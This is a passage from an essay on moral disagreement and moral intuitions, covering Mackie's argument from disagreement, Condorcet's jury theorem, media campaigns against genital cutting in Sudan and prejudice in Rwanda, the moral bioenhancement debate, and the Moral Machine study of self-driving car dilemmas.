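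Some evidence suggests that reactions to specific cases change as well. Awad and colleagues cite research in which approval of sacrificing one person to save others in dilemmas like the footbridge rose over recent decades, reaching about 45% to 60% among people born after 1990. ProSocial World attributes this finding to Western societies. If approval has stayed the same elsewhere, the gap between countries has grown on this question too. This is unconfirmed, because nobody has tracked trolley judgements in 76 countries for forty years.

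## Whether agreement shows that an intuition is right

Some philosophers think that lasting moral disagreement is evidence against objective moral truths. Others think that where people agree, their agreement is evidence that they are right. Both arguments depend on why people agree or disagree.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known version of the first argument in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes its main passages, which amount to this:

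1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups in the same society.
2. Perhaps there are objective values, and most people perceive them badly. Or perhaps people's moral codes just reflect the ways of life they take part in.
3. The second explanation is better.
4. So the variation in moral codes counts against objective values.

Mackie's example for the third step was monogamy. He thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and that they rarely live monogamously because they approve of it. He knew that scientists disagree too, but he thought they do so because they have to speculate from incomplete evidence. People seldom disagree about monogamy for that reason.

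The fourth step is the weakest. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Mackie's "Moral Skepticism"* (2019), a lecture handout, presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which the absence of moral facts best explains the disagreement. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation is compatible with moral facts. People may approve of monogamy only because they grew up with it, and monogamy may still be right. Similarly, most of us believe the earth goes round the sun because a teacher told us so, and that belief is true.

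Mackie's defenders need another premise to argue directly against objective values. The philosopher David Wiggins suggested that if something is true, people will come to agree on it under favourable circumstances. If people would still disagree about morality when they knew the facts, reasoned well and had nothing to gain, it would follow from this premise that objective moral truths either do not exist or are beyond our reach.

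### How realists explain disagreement

Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, usually reply that people disagree because they form their moral judgements in poor conditions. Two people may disagree about the death penalty because one believes it deters murder and the other doesn't. Self-interest also distorts moral judgements more than judgements about chemistry, since few people want to believe that they make their living by doing wrong. Parfit added that people have studied ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

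Other disagreements may be only apparent because, as Wong noted, societies can apply the same values in different conditions. Mackie thought this reply only partly successful. He said that people often condemn an act because it immediately strikes them as wrong, not because they have derived its wrongness from a shared principle. He was probably right about how moral intuitions work, though a realist can answer that a judgement may fit a principle even if nobody derived it from one.

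Realists can also admit that some moral questions have no determinate answer, perhaps because the values involved cannot be compared. But when competent people disagree most fiercely about a question, both sides are often sure it has an answer.

These replies probably account for much disagreement. But a realist could overuse them by assuming that anyone who still disagrees must be biased or misinformed in some way nobody has found. A fair test needs a real disagreement whose causes we know something about.

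### Honour in the American South

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias thought they had found such a disagreement in the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who compared white Northerners and white Southerners in the United States. In 1996 Nisbett and Cohen argued that much of the South had a culture of honour, in which a man is expected to answer an insult with violence. They traced it to settlers descended from herders in places such as Scotland. Where the law was weak, a reputation for violent revenge helped deter cattle thieves.

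Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes two studies comparing Southerners with Northerners. In surveys, white Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to call a man's violent response to an insult "extremely justified" and to disapprove of a man who did not respond violently. The other study tested how employers responded to fictitious job applicants. One applicant had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Another had stolen a car when his family desperately needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated the two alike.

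Doris and Plakias considered the realist explanations for the disagreement. They saw no sign that either group was irrational. Self-interest did not seem to explain the difference, since being ready to fight hardly helps Southerners economically. The two groups also did not seem to disagree about what counts as an insult or to differ in any relevant religious beliefs. Doris and Plakias called the research a "potent counterexample" to the idea that moral disagreement would mostly disappear under ideal conditions, though they did not claim to have ruled out every other explanation.

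Their critics doubted that the two groups disagreed about right and wrong. Southerners may have been more willing to forgive violence without thinking it more permissible. This is a strong objection to the employer study, because an employer can feel sorry for a man who killed his rival in a brawl and still think he should have walked away. The objection is weaker against the surveys, in which Southerners called the violence justified and criticised men who held back.

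Fitzpatrick makes a different objection, based on a theory of moral psychology that Doris's collaborator Stephen Stich had helped develop. If most moral judgements are quick intuitions that people absorbed from those around them, the surveys recorded what Southerners and Northerners had absorbed. Many realists think we discover moral truths through reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and judgements to fit each other. Few people answering a survey have done this, so the surveys cannot show whether the two groups would still disagree if they had.

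If a Southerner who owned no cattle learned that his anger at insults began as a way to protect herds, he might well decide on reflection that the anger deserved less weight. Or he might accept the history and still think that a man who lets others humiliate him has lost something worth fighting for. Nisbett and Cohen's results fit either outcome. They make it harder to assume that ignorance or self-interest lies behind every moral dispute, but they don't show that any dispute would survive careful reflection. Philosophers have never agreed on how much reflection is enough, so a realist can always reply that more is needed.

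Doris and his colleagues' second example comes from unpublished research with American and Chinese students. The students read about a town where the authorities framed and punished an innocent man for a murder to stop a mob that would otherwise have rioted and killed many people. American students of European descent tended to say this was wrong, while Chinese students tended to say it was right and blamed the townspeople for the man's punishment. The two groups agreed about the facts, including how much suffering each choice would cause. As Fitzpatrick notes, the Chinese students' readiness to blame someone suggests that they also cared about the innocent man. So the groups may have ranked the same goods differently, as Berlin would have expected. This is less troubling for realists than a disagreement about what is valuable, but they still have to say which group was right or accept that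 the question has no single answer.

### What to do when equally careful people disagree

Even if there are moral truths, disagreement can be a reason to doubt that we know them. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued that you don't know something if someone else denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. Suppose you think the death penalty is always wrong, and an equally informed and careful friend thinks it is sometimes right. If you can't point to anything that makes her more likely than you to be mistaken, then on McGrath's principle you don't know that the death penalty is always wrong.

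This kind of doubt applies only to contested questions, because McGrath did not think we had to treat an isolated dissenter as an equal. Almost everyone thinks that pain is bad and that parents should look after their children, so a few dissenting philosophers need not worry us much. But this reply gives weight to how many people hold a view, and it is not obvious that we should, since almost everyone once accepted slavery and the isolated dissenters were right.

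### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out in 1785 when numbers do deserve weight. His jury theorem concerns people who choose between two options by majority vote, such as jurors deciding whether a defendant is guilty. It rests on three assumptions:

1. One option is correct, however people vote.
2. Each person has the same chance of choosing it, and that chance is greater than one half.
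3. The votes are independent, so that learning that one person is right does not make it any more or less likely that the others are.

Under these assumptions, a larger group with an odd number of members, to avoid ties, is more likely to reach the correct answer, and a huge group is almost certain to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more often you toss it, the more likely it is that most tosses come up correct.

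Suppose each of three judges is right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, which is already better than a single judge. For a group of any odd size n, in which each person is right with probability p,

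P(majority right) = the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for every k greater than n/2

where k is the number of people who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The results change completely if the judges copy one another, or if each is more likely to be wrong than right.

| Chance that the majority is right | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
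| Each is right 60% of the time, independently | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| All copy one judge, who is right 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Each is right 40% of the time, independently | 40% | 25% | 2% |

For a moral question, it is hard to know whether the first row or the last applies. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann mention an argument that people cannot go on being worse than chance, because anyone who noticed could do better by reversing all their answers. That works for a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, but nobody can check a moral judgement this way, so people could be wrong more often than not for centuries without noticing. Savulescu and colleagues report that many philosophers give an intuition more weight if people in different cultures share it, provided nobody has shown it to be biased. They also point out that almost everyone once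 held views about women and heretics that we now regard as prejudice. On those questions the last row may have applied, and asking more people would only have made the wrong answer look more secure.

### Agreement that people have copied

The second row matters most for proposals to make moral intuitions uniform. Suppose you have no idea which of two answers is right, and you ask people who are each right 60% of the time, whichever answer is correct. One person's opinion moves the odds in favor of their answer from even to 1.5 to 1. If eleven people reach the same answer independently, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, which brings them to about 86 to 1. If ten of the eleven copied the first, the odds are still only 1.5 to 1. Both groups are unanimous, so you can't tell them apart by counting opinions.

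Even occasional copying can make a large group much less reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter has a fixed chance of following an opinion leader and otherwise votes independently. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right only if the chance of following is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is each person's probability of being right when voting independently. For p = 0.6, this limit is one sixth. If each person follows the leader a fifth of the time, then whenever the leader is wrong, each of the others has only a 48% chance of being right (0.8 × 0.6). Most of a very large group will then be wrong too, so the group will be no more reliable than its leader.

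If eleven villages each concluded, without consulting the others, that children should not inherit their parents' debts, their agreement would be quite good evidence that they were right, provided each village was more likely to be right than wrong. But if a government had taught that answer in every village school, and the villagers believed it for that reason, their agreement would add almost nothing to the opinion of whoever wrote the textbook. The same would be true if they had all taken their answer from one preacher or one chatbot. So a campaign to make intuitions uniform can destroy the independence that makes agreement informative. Fitzpatrick makes a similar point about globalisation, remarking that if one culture came to dominate the others, the resulting agreement would be no sign that everyone was approaching the truth.

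A campaign could still make people's views more accurate. If the government had first asked all eleven villages and then taught the majority view, each village would be right about 75% of the time instead of 60%. This would work only once, because the villages' later agreement would add no new information. If the majority had been wrong, no village would still disagree and give people a reason to doubt it.

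People can also lack independence without copying anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and even the heat of the room as influences that can lead many voters into the same error, even in a secret ballot. For moral intuitions, the shared influence could be human nature. If people in 42 countries rank the trolley cases the same way because evolution gave everyone an aversion to pushing people, the 42 results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 42. Slave-owning societies that had never heard of each other also shared an influence, because powerful people in each of them profited from slavery.

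This creates a problem for Condorcet's theorem. Votes become independent if we consider only cases in which all the shared influences are the same. But in some of those cases the shared influence is misleading, as when an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Each juror will then probably be wrong, so the second assumption fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace it with a weaker one, that people are competent more often than they are incompetent. Suppose that each person is right with probability 0.6 on 70% of questions, and with probability 0.4 on the other 30%, where something misleads everyone. One person is then right 54% of the time, a group of 11 about 60%, and a group of 101 about 69%. No group, however large, can do better than 70%. Larger groups are still more reliable on average, but their mistakes are mostly on the questions where something misleads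 everyone.

Dietrich and Spiekermann think discussion can make groups more reliable because people who exchange evidence become better judges, even though hearing the same arguments may also seem to make their judgments less independent. If the eleven villages had met and argued about inherited debt, their agreement could have been stronger evidence than eleven separate guesses, provided the villagers examined the arguments and did not just defer to the richest village.

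People who judge independently may still all reach the same conclusion, and their agreement is most informative when they do. Condorcet's theorem therefore gives us a reason to protect people's freedom to judge for themselves, but not to preserve their differences if they stop disagreeing of their own accord.

### What a relativist would say

A relativist would reject Condorcet's first assumption, at least for disputes between societies. On this view, if polygamy is right by one society's standards and wrong by another's, there is no single fact that both are trying to discover. A survey finding that most societies condemned polygamy would therefore be no evidence that their standard was correct.

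A relativist could still use the theorem within a society, because its members may misread their own basic standards. If the members judge independently, and each is more likely than not to interpret the standards correctly, a majority will probably interpret them better than one person would.

The theorem also cannot prove that moral truths exist, since it assumes that there is a correct answer. Mackie argued that "intersubjectivity is not objectivity", because even if everyone valued the same things, valuing might be just something that people do.

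Realists can also argue that the discovery of a truth best explains why people have converged on some questions, such as the wrongness of slavery. But Mackie's appeal to ways of life may also explain this convergence, because people who no longer live in a slave economy have less reason to defend one. The near-universal approval of returning favours is just as easy to explain, since groups whose members help one another tend to do better. Realists need cases where people came to agree even though their interests and ways of life favoured different views. Slaveholders who freed the people they owned, at great cost to themselves, are better evidence than a country that condemned slavery after it had stopped being profitable.

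### Diverse problem-solvers

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a stronger claim for diversity in 2004. Their computer model arranged 2,000 points in a circle, gave each a random value, and had problem-solvers search for the highest one. Each problem-solver had its own rule for which nearby points to check, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when it could find no improvement. In a team, the next member continued from where the last one stopped. Teams chosen at random did slightly better on average than teams of the best individuals, because the best individuals tended to use similar rules and so got stuck in the same places.

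Hong and Page also proved a theorem with a similar conclusion. They assumed that no single problem-solver always finds the best solution, but that somebody in the population can improve on any worse one. If you pick the top performers from an enormous population that includes many copies of each type, you may get a team of identical members, who do no better together than any one of them would alone. A large enough random team will almost certainly include whoever is needed for the next improvement.

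In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson found a mistake in the theorem. An extra assumption could repair it, but she argued that the repaired version was trivial. If somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution, it is hardly surprising that a team containing all the necessary people beats many copies of one imperfect person. She also argued that the computer experiment showed the benefits of randomness, which programmers already use to stop a search from getting stuck, not diversity. Her criticism seriously weakens the claim that Hong and Page had proved mathematically that diversity beats ability. It does not affect the more modest point that adding copies of a thinker who is stuck does not help.

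Even this modest point applies only partly to morality. Hong and Page's problem-solvers search in different ways, but they all agree on which of two solutions is better. People who share a moral aim can be in a similar position. If the members of a village council all want to divide scarce water according to need, a farmer, a nurse and a widow may each notice hardships that the others missed, and all can recognise a better plan. But suppose the farmer thinks that people who dug the well should get more water, and the nurse thinks every household should get the same. A change that the farmer considers an improvement will then seem worse to the nurse. Adding more people with different values may help each member understand what the others care about, but it won't give the council a shared standard for comparing plans.

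## By what means moral intuitions may be changed

Making moral intuitions more alike requires changing some people's intuitions, and the value of the resulting agreement depends partly on the method. If people agree only because they copied one another, their agreement is little evidence that they are right. People may also object to others changing their sense of right and wrong, even if the change is an improvement.

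### Three tests

We can compare methods of changing moral intuitions by asking whether people can see and resist the influence, whether the method works by giving them reasons, and whether they can undo the change if it proves to be a mistake. A method may meet only some of these criteria. For example, the effect of a drug that made people generous for an afternoon would wear off, but the drug would not give them any reason to be generous.

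| Means | Can people see and resist it? | Does it work through reasons? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they hear a better argument |
| Schooling | Young children mostly can't | Only if pupils may question what they learn | Partly, since early reactions can outlast beliefs |
| Law | They can see it, but resisting has a price | It gives a reason to obey, which may not be a reason to agree | Yes, if opponents may campaign for repeal |
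| Media campaigns | Only if they recognise the campaign | Sometimes | Usually, and the effect may fade anyway |
| Biomedical enhancement | Adults can refuse it if it is voluntary | No, though it may leave people able to reason | Perhaps for drugs, hardly for genetic changes |

In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* (2015), the philosopher G. Owen Schaefer objects to many ways of changing people's morals but largely exempts argument, because it appeals to reasons and leaves the listener to decide. However, argument often fails, as it did with the people who kept condemning the brother and sister in Haidt's story after running out of reasons.

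Schooling is harder to judge, because a seven-year-old can hardly resist her teacher and every society has to teach its children something. Schaefer objects to lessons that drill principles into pupils without reflection. He wants state schools to teach pupils how to think through moral questions without insisting on the answers, though he allows parents more freedom with their own children. His advice suits teenagers discussing euthanasia better than nursery children, whose teacher has to stop them from biting each other without debating it first.

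A law can change what people do without changing their intuitions. For this reason, Schaefer thinks his objections largely don't apply to punishment, provided the state doesn't punish people for holding or spreading an opinion. But people who still believe in a practice may hide it. *Changing gender norms around female genital mutilation/cutting (FGM/C)* describes research from Senegal, which bans genital cutting. Older women there take full responsibility for the practice to protect male relatives from prosecution.

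### Films about genital cutting in Sudan

Between 2006 and 2014, the share of Sudanese women aged 15 to 49 who had undergone genital cutting fell only from 89% to 87%, according to *Decision-making in the practice of female genital mutilation or cutting in Sudan*. This share responds slowly to changes in the practice because it includes women who were cut decades earlier. But campaigners had long been trying to end the practice, and some of their campaigns had provoked a backlash.

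Vogt, Zaid and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting*, started from evidence that people in communities where cutting is common disagree about it, even within the same household. International campaigners had often assumed that everyone in these communities supports cutting, so opposition has to come from outside. The researchers made four 90-minute films about an extended family in rural Sudan, all with the same main plot of love and intrigue. Three of the films each included about 27 minutes in which the family argued over whether to cut its daughters. The fourth, the control, had only the main plot.

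In the "values" film, the mothers ask whether Samia, a young woman, is well behaved because her parents had her cut or because her mother raised her well. They also watch a well-known sheikh, playing himself, explain that Islam does not require cutting. In the "marriageability" film, the parents worry about whether uncut daughters will find husbands, then realise that the girls could marry within the extended family until other families give up cutting too. The third film combines both sets of arguments.

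Vogt and colleagues describe their approach as non-judgemental, and none of the films portrays supporters of cutting as villains. But the films are not neutral. In all three, the grandfather finally approves of abandoning the practice, which he compares to facial scarring, another Sudanese custom in decline.

Vogt and colleagues showed the films in two experiments and measured attitudes with an implicit association test, which infers what people associate with good or bad from how quickly they sort words and pictures. An unpopular opinion is harder to hide on such a test than in an interview.

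In the first experiment, 189 people in five communities each watched a randomly chosen film and took the test immediately afterwards. Of those who saw the control film, 35.6% had positive associations with uncut girls, compared with 66.7% to 72.9% of those who saw one of the three films about cutting. These three films had similar effects, raising scores by 0.55 to 0.64 standard deviations.

The second experiment involved 7,729 people in 122 communities. Vogt and colleagues combined neighbouring communities into 88 groups and showed each group one film, so that people who had seen different films would be less likely to discuss them. They tested people several weeks before the film and about a week after. This time only the combined film had a clear effect, of about 10% to 11% of a standard deviation. Most of the change came from people who were initially less negative about uncut girls,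 and those who were most negative did not change. Fading may explain some of the difference between the two experiments' results, but different people took part. Nobody knows how long the remaining effect lasted because, as Nature Asia points out, the researchers measured attitudes only once after each film.

The experiments also did not measure whether parents later cut their daughters. Vogt and colleagues found that communities with more positive attitudes to uncut girls had lower rates of cutting (a correlation of −0.42 across 45 communities), but this doesn't show that a film which changes attitudes will change what parents do.

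The films do fairly well on the three tests. Participants consented after a briefing, the characters offered one another reasons, and a single screening seems unlikely to have fixed anyone's opinion for life. A larger campaign might do worse. In the University of Zurich's *Genital Female Cutting*, Vogt suggests that producers could include such messages in ordinary entertainment, "in an ethical and balanced way", and her colleague Charles Efferson says that documentaries risk "preaching to the converted". Entertainment has the advantage of reaching viewers who would avoid a film about cutting, but it reaches them partly because they don't know that they are watching one. A broadcaster could tell them who paid for the message without spoiling the story.

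Outsiders may not need to bring in a new morality, because people within a culture often disagree already. UNICEF's Swiss committee paid for most of the Sudanese study, but the disagreement shown on screen was local. The outsiders still chose which side would win the argument. Vogt and colleagues also accept that their method might work less well where nearly everyone supports cutting.

Sudan's government has run a larger campaign called Saleema, which means "whole" or "unharmed" and gives people a positive word for an uncut girl. *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation* (Evans, Donahue and colleagues, 2019) describes the campaign's aim as creating a new social norm. *Qualitative evaluation of the Saleema campaign to eliminate female genital mutilation* reports that participants in 72 focus groups responded well to the campaign's posters. This suggests that people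 will accept a local campaign against cutting, but the focus groups did not test whether the films' effect would recur, and participants may have praised the government's posters out of politeness.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

In 1994, a Rwandan radio station encouraged listeners to attack the Tutsi minority during a genocide that killed about three quarters of the country's Tutsi. Ten years later, the charity La Benevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), to promote reconciliation. In it, two fictional communities turn violent over land and government favours. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace in defiance of their leaders.

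Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested *Musekeweya* with 480 people in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to hear it and the other to hear a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, research assistants played four episodes to each group. Interviewers then asked listeners about their own beliefs and about social norms, meaning how Rwandans behave or should behave.

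The programme did little to change its listeners' beliefs. They were no more likely to think that mass violence builds up gradually or that bystanders share responsibility for it, and they were slightly less likely to think that people can recover from trauma. Many had lived through the genocide, and some answered from experience, including one who said that the violence "fell upon us like a sudden rain".

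But the programme did change answers about norms. Listeners were more likely to say people should speak up when they disagree, and less likely to say they would advise their children to marry within their own group. Someone with a 50% chance of giving that advice would have had about a 40% chance after listening to *Musekeweya* for a year. Yet listeners were no more convinced than the control group that intermarriage brings peace.

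Paluck also recorded what people did when they thought the study was over. At a farewell party, each community received a stereo and a set of tapes to share, and someone usually proposed giving them to the local authority. Somebody challenged this proposal in five of the six *Musekeweya* communities and in only one of the six others. Six pairs is a small sample, but the communities were making a real decision about something valuable, so it is hard to explain the result as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

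Paluck concludes that it may be easier to reduce prejudiced behaviour by changing norms than by changing beliefs. The programme may still have changed some moral views, because some of her "norms" were moral judgements, such as whether we should keep quiet when we disagree, and several of her "beliefs" were factual, such as whether mass violence comes suddenly. However, the belief about bystanders was moral, and it did not change.

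This suggests that outsiders can influence what people do by changing what they think their neighbours accept, even without convincing them. That is useful but calls for caution. Learning that my neighbours tolerate mixed marriages helps me predict how they will react if my daughter makes one, but it doesn't show that they are right. Norms can also make killing seem acceptable, and Paluck cites research finding that many killers in the genocide acted without strong personal prejudice. A programme that invented a tolerance nobody felt would also be deceiving its audience. An unusual point in *Musekeweya*'s favour is that it made listeners more willing to contradict people in authority, and such listeners can also contradict a radio programme.

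In a follow-up in the Democratic Republic of Congo, published in 2010, Paluck tested whether encouraging discussion would help. Some listeners heard only a radio drama, while others also heard a talk show that invited them to discuss it. The second group talked more but were less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked. The study did not repeat the Rwandan comparison, so it neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result. It does show that discussion can make people less tolerant, even though it does so well on the three tests.

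### The case for moral enhancement

*Moral Neuroenhancement* (Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, 2017) roughly defines moral enhancement as the deliberate improvement of a person's character, motives or behaviour. Schooling would count, but most of the debate is about drugs, brain stimulation and genetic engineering.

The best-known argument for using biomedical methods comes from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in the chapter *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out* of their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that science has given us the power to harm people on the other side of the world and people not yet born, while our sympathy still extends mainly to those around us. We are using up the earth's resources, and shortages could lead to wars with weapons of mass destruction. They think democracies will not prevent this unless most voters become willing to make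 sacrifices for strangers. People have taught morality for 2,500 years, but moral progress has been modest compared with technical progress, partly because every generation has to learn morality afresh. Persson and Savulescu therefore think we should also look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

They believe such ways may exist because these motives have a biological basis. They cite a study of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Identical twins tended to make and accept similar offers, while fraternal twins did not. This suggests that genes influence people's sense of fairness, but not that anyone could make a drug to improve it.

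A nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin can make people more trusting and generous. But *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) reports experiments in which people who had received it were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own to save a group. A spray that increases favouritism would make Persson and Savulescu's problem worse. They describe the research as still in its infancy. In 2012 they conceded that researchers had found no sufficiently precise means and "perhaps they never will", which the Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014) quotes against them.

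If a safe method existed, Persson and Savulescu would want some children to receive it. They argue that children don't consent to moral education either, and that those who receive the treatment are unlikely to regret it later. But their approval would prove little, since a treatment that changed their values could also change what they approve of. Gaus's *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement* discusses the work of the philosophers Farah Focquaert and Martje Schermer, who distinguish methods that act on the brain from those that act on the mind. Because a sudden change in oneself can be upsetting, they recommend warning people beforehand and counselling them afterwards. This would help adults see the influence and decide whether to endorse it, but it would help a small child much less.

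### Schaefer's defence of dissent

Schaefer distinguishes two kinds of moral enhancement. Direct enhancement tries to give people the particular beliefs, motives or behaviour that the enhancer thinks right, for example by teaching everyone that euthanasia is wrong. Indirect enhancement tries to make people better at working out what is right, for example by teaching them to spot contradictions in their own views. He objects to direct enhancement of whole populations, whether by drugs, propaganda or dogmatic schooling.

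Schaefer's main reason comes from Mill. The enhancers are fallible, and if their programme succeeds, fewer people will hold the views that could show them their mistake. Most government policies can also be wrong, but they leave critics free to say so. Schaefer adds that people should reach their moral views by their own reasoning, rather than have someone else's will substituted for their own.

An enhancer might try to avoid controversy by promoting only altruism and justice. Schaefer replies that people who praise justice disagree about what it is, and about how much altruism morality demands. Another proposal is to adjust people's basic intuitions and let them reason from there. Schaefer rejects this too, because intuitions are part of reasoning and often supply its premises. And if an enhancer's basic intuition differs from someone else's, she has no independent way to check that hers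 is better. This last objection may be too strong, since we can sometimes discredit an intuition by tracing its source, as Singer does, but it holds for the many intuitions that we can't discredit this way.

A good argument that convinces everybody also reduces dissent, but people who changed their minds for a reason can change them back when the reason fails. If a drug had removed the feeling that made cruelty look wrong, they might no longer understand what a critic was talking about.

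Persson and Savulescu reply that they want to strengthen people's desire to do what they believe is just, and to leave the questions of what justice is and who deserves our concern to moral reasoning. A voter who already thinks she owes something to future generations would become more likely to act on that belief. Schaefer accepts much of this. He counts helping people to act on their own considered judgements as indirect enhancement, and he would let adults take drugs for that purpose.

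The reply is less convincing for altruism, because increasing sympathy will also change which acts seem wrong. Strengthening people's resolve can also make them act worse when their judgement is bad. Schaefer discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over Jim, a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to do it. If Huck had taken a pill for weakness of will, he would have handed Jim over. Schaefer thinks such cases are unusual. That may be true of us, but they were probably more common among people who had grown up believing in slavery.

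Persson and Savulescu can also argue that, in an emergency, a society is better off losing some useful dissent than destroying itself. Schaefer admits that his objections may not be decisive if human survival depends on enhancement. But he recalls Mill's example of Marcus Aurelius, a wise emperor who persecuted Christians because he thought society would fall apart without a common religion. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* argues that the programme could work as advertised only if it covered a whole society, and Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that morally imperfect people would have to run it.

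Even if their reply succeeds, it offers little to people who want more uniform intuitions. A pill that made everyone act on their own sense of justice would make people who believe in equality insist more on equal shares, and people who believe in just deserts insist more on rewarding effort. To make them agree, someone would have to decide which side was right and alter the other, which is the kind of enhancement Schaefer's argument counts against most strongly.

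## Whose intuitions should guide a self-driving car

A self-driving car whose brakes have failed may be unable to avoid killing someone. A human driver in that position acts on reflex, but programmers can decide in advance whom the car should spare, and every car that runs their software will follow the same rule. The largest study of what people want that rule to be used a website called the Moral Machine to collect answers from visitors from almost every country.

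### The Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, is based on a website they launched in June 2016 and later translated from English into nine other languages. The site also hosted the trolley cases that they compared across 42 countries, but its main feature was a series of dilemmas about a self-driving car. In one, the brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred in each of thirteen dilemmas per session. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

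The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the age of the potential victims and whether they were crossing legally. One click can't show which factor mattered to the visitor, since the three people in the car were younger than the pedestrians but also law-abiding. But the site mixed the factors at random, so over millions of decisions the influence of the others averages out. The researchers could then calculate, for each factor,

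effect = probability of sparing people with the feature − probability of sparing people with the opposite feature

The effect of age was 0.49. When a younger group faces an older one, exactly one group survives, so their probabilities of being spared add up to 1. The effect therefore means that visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. If everyone had ignored age, the effect would have been zero.

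| Preference | Effect |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| High social status over low | 0.35 |
| Fit people over large people | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these made much difference to the results or reversed a preference. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more.

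### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped those whose nine effects were most alike. This produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France, and some former French territories.

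The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters favoured pedestrians crossing legally to about the same extent.

Most countries therefore agreed on the direction of each preference but differed in its strength. That difference might not matter if a car had to choose between one child and one elderly man, since a majority in both Brazil and Japan might spare the child. But if the choice were between one child and two elderly men, it would depend on how much weight age should get relative to the number of lives, and people in the two countries might choose differently.

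Preferences also varied with culture and economic inequality. In countries that researchers classify as individualistic, people had stronger preferences for saving more lives and for saving the young, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 across 87 countries. Awad and colleagues suggest that collectivistic cultures put more emphasis on respect for older people. In countries with greater economic inequality, visitors were more inclined to spare an executive over a homeless person (a correlation of 0.41 across 98 countries). This is a good reason not to program cars to follow each country's preferences. If living with inequality leads people to value the poor less, cars that followed local opinion would further disadvantage the poor.

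### What the researchers hoped for

Awad and colleagues wanted to move towards "universal machine ethics", or at least to identify the obstacles. They proposed the three strongest preferences (for sparing humans, more lives and the young) as starting points for discussion. They thought broad agreement was necessary because people won't buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the roads, if they find the cars' ethics repellent. The similarities within each cluster encouraged them, though they thought the split between individualistic and collectivistic cultures might be an obstacle.

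Savulescu and colleagues point out that the three strongest preferences worldwide are not the strongest everywhere. In the Eastern cluster, the preference for the young was weaker than the preference for people crossing legally. So anyone who wants to build on the strongest preferences must first decide whether to use those of the whole world or those of the place where the car will drive.

The researchers acknowledged that their scenarios assumed the car knows for certain who is in front of it and who will die, which no real car does. They also acknowledged that visitors to their website had chosen to take part and were mostly young, college-educated men. When they reweighted the American answers to match the population by sex, age, income and education, the order of the preferences hardly changed. This suggests that those four traits didn't skew the order much, but other traits that lead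 people to visit such a website may have. Awad and colleagues add that their visitors probably resemble the people who will buy self-driving cars first. That makes the visitors' answers useful to a manufacturer who wants to sell cars, but the cars will also endanger people who would never buy one, such as an elderly woman who has never been online and walks to the shops.

### The German rules

In 2017, a German government ethics commission issued the first official guidelines on how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable accidents. Its seventh rule puts human life above animal life, as most visitors to the Moral Machine would. Its ninth rule leaves open whether programmers may sacrifice fewer people to save more, but prohibits any distinction between people by personal features, including age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids those who create traffic risks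 to sacrifice people who are not involved.

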